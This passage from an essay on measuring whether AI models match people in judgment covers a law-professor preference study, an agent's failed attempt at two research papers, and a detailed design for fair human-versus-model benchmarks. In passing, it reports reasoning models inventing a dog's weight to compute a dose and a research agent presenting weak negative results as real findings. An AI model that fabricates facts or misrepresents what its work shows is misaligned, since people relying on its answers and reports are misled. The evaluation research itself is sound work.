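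Some of the questions rested on a false premise, such as why every contract has to be in writing, when most don't. A good answer corrects the mistake instead of inventing a reason for it. Models have a poor record on questions with something wrong or missing. For example, the reasoning models made up a dog's weight to calculate its dose. But the professors also preferred the models' answers when the premise was false, with no significant difference from other kinds of question.

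This is encouraging, but the test is small. Its forty questions are split into several unequal groups, and only a few have a false premise. A preference for one answer also doesn't show how often the professor or the model spotted the false premise. If both correct the student, the model can win by explaining the correction better, and one answer is still preferred even if both miss the problem.

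The professors judged the answers in August 2025. To include later models, Salinas and colleagues used another model, Llama 4 Maverick, as the judge, after checking that it could predict the professors' majority choices about as well as the most typical professor. It ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first, and all the models above the professors on average. But it ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, so either newer models don't always give better answers or the automated judge's preferences differ from the professors'.

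### Two research projects

Research demands judgment over a much longer period. Researchers have to choose a promising idea, decide what evidence would settle it and recognise when it has failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agent had six days for each, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and access to the web and computing power. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

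They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent did all the engineering without help and suggested research directions close to those the authors had taken. But it tested those ideas on small synthetic or hand-built datasets, and when the tests failed, it presented the weak negative results as real findings. In both projects it gave up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. It left more than half of its budget for model calls unspent.

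The agent sent its drafts to AI reviewers through dozens of rounds of revision, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the problems that the authors raised later, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats to the text instead of redesigning the experiments. Like the models that noticed an impossible engineering problem, it had a signal that something was wrong but made a poor decision about how to respond.

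The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues concede this but argue that blind review by a conference would be worse. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, the second would reject about half of those the first accepts. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions would produce at least one acceptance 88% of the time.

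Two papers from one field are a tiny sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding system and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model or software probably didn't cause them. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

No people were given the same six days as the agent, and the original authors had worked on their questions for months. The rejections show that the agent fell short of a good conference paper, but a capable researcher with less than a week might well have fallen short too. Grades for finished papers also don't show whether an agent would pick the better of two ideas, or predict which of two experiments will work, more often than an expert.

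### Are open-ended tasks falling behind?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A plausible reason to expect such a gap is that developers can train a model on millions of problems that a computer can mark, but they can't easily mark a research plan or a legal strategy.

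Their evidence is the experiment with the two papers. All three also took part in that experiment, so it isn't independent support. It could show at most that a chasm exists. Showing that the chasm is *growing* would require measuring performance on both kinds of task at two dates. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly, which should eventually provide those measurements.

The study with law professors is the best evidence against the claim that models are much worse at open-ended work. If they were, their lead should shrink as questions move from recalling a case to applying or evaluating the law, but it hardly does. Gemini won 77% of comparisons on recalling cases and statutes, and 74% on hypothetical cases, its worst category.

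Length may explain more than open-endedness does.

| | A computer can check the result | Experts have to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Short task | Medical multiple-choice exams: models score highly | Questions about contracts: professors preferred models 75% of the time |
| Long task | Speeding up the training of a small language model: agents beat the human baseline | AI research papers: the original authors rejected both |

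On these results, agents can manage long tasks if they get ongoing feedback on their progress, and they can answer short open-ended questions. They fail when a task is both long and open-ended. But the four results use different models and very different human standards. Beating a professor's quick answer to a student is much easier than writing a paper for a top conference.

The script concordance tests don't fit this pattern, because their questions are short and models still trailed senior doctors. The models' age doesn't fully explain this gap. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 52% on those tests, while Gemini 2.5 Pro beat all but one of the law professors.

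The two tasks have different requirements. In an answer about contracts, a model can set out the considerations on each side, which readers will often find more useful than a bare conclusion. A script concordance question requires it to weigh the considerations and give a single number, and the models moved their answers too far. The models in Katz and Zamir's experiments also had to decide, and they ignored the considerations on one side entirely. Models may have become good at explaining difficult decisions well before they became good at making them.

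## What a convincing comparison would look like

Testing that idea, or any claim that models are catching up with people, requires a study in which both answer the same questions at more than one date. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the American standards agency, consistent practices for evaluating AI are "only beginning to emerge", but enough guidance exists to sketch such a study. Each year, for several years, it would give a large set of new questions to the best models, the general public, working professionals and top experts.

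### Choosing the questions

Testers should choose questions without considering which ones models get wrong. They could draw facts at random from reference works, or sample what people ask librarians, doctors and lawyers. Many benchmark makers instead select questions that models get wrong. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, its developers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026).

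Suppose a group of people, an old model and a new model each get 70% of 1,000 questions right. A tester keeps only the 300 questions that the old model missed. These tend to be hard, so the people and the new model each get only half of them right.

| | All 1,000 questions | The 300 that the old model missed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 50% |
| Old model | 70% | 0% |
| New model | 70% | 50% |

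The filtered test shows a gap of 50 points and then shows the new model closing it, although all three are equally good.

A filter can also affect one model much more than another. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, took multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's exam for judges and removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the four options alone, without seeing the question. On the remaining questions, Haiku picked the right option 20% of the time without the question, less than the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, still scored 52%. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) says that filtering can also remove from a test whole skills that models have already mastered.

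Keeping only the questions a model missed also raises the share of faulty questions. If 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer key, and the model gets 90% of the others right, it will miss 97 sound questions and probably be marked wrong on all 30 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 3% to 24%.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* Physicists reviewed 152 GPT-5.6 Sol answers that graders had marked wrong on three benchmarks built from existing exercises and exams. Only four of these failures were the model's mistakes. The rest came from bad questions, bad answer keys or graders that didn't recognise a right answer in a different form. After the review, the model's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47% to 79%.

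That review was one-sided, though. The physicists looked only at questions the model had failed, so they would have missed any wrong answer in the key that the model happened to match. The model averaged about 96 right answers out of 202 before the review and 91 out of 116 after it, so its percentage score rose only because questions were removed. A fairer check would cover every question that either the model or the people missed, with reviewers who don't know which of them missed it.

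A deeper problem with questions about judgment is that people may disagree with the answer key. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 117 people questions from nine tests of common sense and social understanding, and their answers matched the keys only 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks were supportive, people matched the key 45% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. A model that had learned that key would look superhuman on the test. For judgment, the study should therefore favor questions that events will settle, such as forecasts.

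The mix of easy and hard questions can change who scores higher, even if every answer in the key is right. Suppose people get 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, and a model gets 98% and 50%. If 80% of the questions are easy, the model scores higher, 88.4% to 88%. If 80% are hard, people score higher, 67% to 59.6%. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prove that a benchmark can reverse a ranking only if its mix of difficulty is far enough from the mix the tester cares about. They suggest an even spread of difficulty when nobody knows the right mix. A study of everyday reliability could instead copy the mix that people meet in practice and report the results for easy and hard questions separately.

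### Choosing the people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, recommends testing a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school and scoring a model by the percentage of them it beats. This works for comparing a model with the general public, but most people who ask a chatbot about a contract want to know how it compares with a lawyer, so the study needs the other two groups as well.

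A convincing comparison must also report results for laypeople and specialists separately. If 90 laypeople get 20% of a set of legal questions right and ten specialists get 85%, their combined average is 26.5%, which describes neither group.

Each group has to be large enough to show how much its members differ. *AwarenessBench* (2026) is unusually clear about its human participants, who were 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers, each paid $70 for up to five hours' work. But if individual scores typically vary by 10 points, the average for a group of 12 has a margin of error of about 6 points, compared with 2 points for a group of 100. *ConfidenceBench* used a single volunteer, so its results can't show how much people vary.

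Testers should pick the top experts by their earlier record, not by their scores in the study. If 100 people who each average 70% take a 100-question test, the luckiest will score about 81. Treating that person as the top expert would raise the human baseline by 11 points through luck alone. Picking the best of many models by their scores in the study would inflate the AI result in the same way.

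*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) also recommends excluding members of the research team, running a small pilot to check that people understand the task, and randomizing the order of questions so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same ones. It mentions one claim that a program had beaten people at classifying images, which was based on a single human annotator.

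### Equal conditions

People and models should get the same instructions, answer format and tools, as Burnell and colleagues recommend. If a search engine adds 20 points to anyone's score and only one side has it, equally knowledgeable sides will score 20 points apart. The simplest solution is to run the test twice, once from memory and once with search for everyone.

The human groups also have to work without AI, and probably under supervision. If people would get 60% right by themselves, but a fifth of them secretly copy a chatbot that gets 90% right, the group will score 66%. People who are allowed to use AI are worth testing too, but as a separate group.

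Equal time for people and models is hard to define because a model can read in minutes what takes a person a day. Suppose a lawyer answers 60% of questions correctly with a minute for each and 85% with an hour, while a model gets 75% either way. The model would come out ahead at one minute but behind at an hour. A study could use two limits, one for a quick reply and one for careful work, and report what each answer cost.

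Older comparisons often failed on more basic points. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* reports that people and models were tested on different portions of SuperGLUE, a set of language tests on which models seemed to have overtaken people. On BoolQ, its set of yes-or-no questions, the human score of 89.0% came from 100 questions, about 3% of the test. Sampling alone gives that score a margin of error of about 6 points, more than the best listed model's 3.4-point lead. Where it was reported, pay for SuperGLUE's human participants ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour.

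Pay should also depend on performance, and the same scoring rule should apply to both sides. In the film-question experiments, a stake of just 10 cents made unaided people guess less.

### Four measures from the same answers

Each participant would answer every question and state the probability that the answer is right. Then, knowing the penalty for a mistake, they would decide whether to submit or withhold the answer. This would measure accuracy, calibration, discrimination and abstention in a single session.

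Reporting only one of them can name the wrong winner. Accuracy alone, for example, can favour whichever side guesses more.

### Repeating the study

Models won't have seen the answers to new questions, but those questions may be easier or harder than last year's. The study therefore also needs *anchor questions*, a secret set repeated every year among the new ones, to distinguish changes in ability from changes in difficulty.

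A standard model from educational testing, which Sun and colleagues use to estimate difficulty, shows how this works. It treats the chance of a right answer as

chance of being right = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Suppose people score 80% in the first year and a model scores 60%. Two years later they score 92% and 80%, so the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 12. But if they still score 80% and 60% on the anchor questions, neither has improved. Lowering every question's difficulty by 1 in the formula produces almost exactly the 92% and 80% scores.

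*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many models and tests on one scale, using a whole benchmark as the anchor. Choosing a different anchor changed the estimates very little, though the comparison included only models. When AA-Omniscience's questions changed, models that had taken both versions could serve as a link between them, but no people had taken either.

Anchor questions become unreliable if they leak, and testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. Comparing scores on the anchors and the new questions can help detect a leak. If a model gains 15 points on the anchors but only 5 on the new questions, while people's scores stay the same on both, the anchors have probably ended up in its training data. Burnell and colleagues recommend private questions and an independent audit.

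People also need to take the test every year. A human score from one date, such as the 2024 score of ForecastBench's superforecasters, can't show whether people have improved since.

### Closing on which scale?

Even perfect data can support opposite headlines. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 20% to 10%, while people's falls from 4% to 1%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate | 20% | 10% |
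| People's error rate | 4% | 1% |
| Gap in percentage points | 16 | 9 |
| Model's error rate divided by people's | 5 | 10 |
| Gap in ability, by the formula above | 1.8 | 2.4 |

The gap has almost halved in points but doubled as a ratio. By the testing formula, it has grown by about a third if all the questions are equally difficult.

Percentage points suit someone deciding whether to replace a person with a model, because they give the number of extra mistakes, which fell from 160 to 90 per 1,000 questions. But a gap in points has to shrink eventually if both sides approach perfection, even if the model never catches up in any other sense. If both halve their error rates, from 20% to 10% and from 4% to 2%, the gap drops from 16 points to 8 while the ratio of error rates stays at 5. The ratio is better for asking whether models are improving faster than people.

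In forecasting, for example, Good Judgment calculated a 50% larger error for the best AI in April 2026. That sounds like a wide gap, but the same gap on the Brier Index, 80.3 against 75.8, sounds narrow. A study should therefore publish the error rates themselves, and its designers should choose the main scale before they see any results.

### How many questions?

Suppose people get 60% right and a model gets 65%. The testers want at most a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, the usual significance level, and an 80% chance of detecting this one, known as the study's power. If the two sides answer separate sets of questions, the number of independent answers each side needs is

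n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen risk and power. The middle term is the random variation in the two sides' answers. Halving the difference to 2.5 points would roughly quadruple the number needed.

A *paired* design, in which both sides answer the same questions, can need far fewer. A very hard question lowers both scores, so it largely cancels out when the tester subtracts one from the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula, in which the variation shrinks by twice the covariance, a measure of how far the two sides find the same questions hard. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the covariance here is about 0.117, and

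n = 7.85 × (0.4675 − 2 × 0.117) / 0.05² ≈ 730

If they find quite different questions hard, pairing saves less, and with no correlation it saves nothing.

Asking each question several times also makes smaller differences detectable. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, having two models answer each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. People would remember their earlier answers, so several different people can answer each question instead.

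The word "independent" is easy to overlook. Fifteen people who answer 98 questions each also produce 1,470 answers, but a strong participant will do well on most of them. If m is the number of answers per person and r the correlation between one person's answers, the answers are worth only

number of answers / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. With r at just 0.05, that is about 250. Related questions cause the same trouble. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error, the usual measure of random variation in a score, was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing in which typical evaluations of models understated their standard errors by 40–60%. If the true standard error is twice the reported one, a study needs four times as many answers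 as its designers think.

A change in the gap is harder to measure than the gap itself, because both years' estimates contain random error. With 1,000 paired questions a year and the figures above, the margin of error is 3.0 points for the gap and 4.2 points for the change between two years. With 3,000 questions a year, the margins are 1.7 and 2.4. Three hundred people could answer 100 questions each, which would give ten human answers to every question. Finding that many top experts would be very expensive, so their results would have wider margins.

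### Results that would settle the matter

The designers have to define the verdicts in advance, or they can call almost any result progress. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state whether they set their thresholds before or after running a test. In the table, people start 12 points ahead, each year has 3,000 paired questions, and the designers have decided that a difference of less than 3 points doesn't matter in practice.

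| Verdict | Rule | Example, first year to last |
|---|---|---|
| Closing | The gap has shrunk by more than the margin of error, but people may still be 3 or more points ahead | 12 to 6 |
| Closed | People are less than 3 points ahead, even at the top of the margin of error | 12 to 1 |
| Stalled | People are still ahead, and any change is smaller than 3 points, even allowing for the margin of error | 12 to 12 |
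| Widening | The gap has grown by more than the margin of error | 12 to 16 |
| Undecided | Anything else | 12 to 10 |

The last row matters because failing to find a difference doesn't show equality. A tiny study would nearly always find "no significant gap" and "no significant change", so people could cite it as evidence both that models have caught up and that progress has stalled. These rules count such a result as undecided. The designers should also apply the rules to the ratio of error rates, with a margin suited to that scale, and call the result mixed if the two scales lead to different conclusions.

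A convincing comparison would reach a separate conclusion for each measure and each group of people, so that the main views could be proved wrong. Amodei suspected that models confabulate less often than people. He would be wrong about the general public if models submitted a larger share of wrong answers with high confidence when both worked from memory under the same penalty for errors. He could be right about the public but wrong about specialists in their own field.

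Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy was rising faster than reliability. If that pattern extends to the comparison with people, the accuracy gap should close while the gap in discrimination stalls. If both gaps closed at a similar pace, that would count heavily against their view. The "growing chasm" that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe requires models to improve more slowly on open-ended tasks than on those a computer can check. They would be wrong if blind experts judged research plans and legal strategy and found the gap with professionals closing just as fast on those tasks.

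Good Judgment expects people to keep an advantage where data are sparse and circumstances are changing. A test of this prediction would have superforecasters and models answer such questions under the conditions Good Judgment has asked for. A finding that the gap has closed on those questions would count against the prediction, however well people still did on others.
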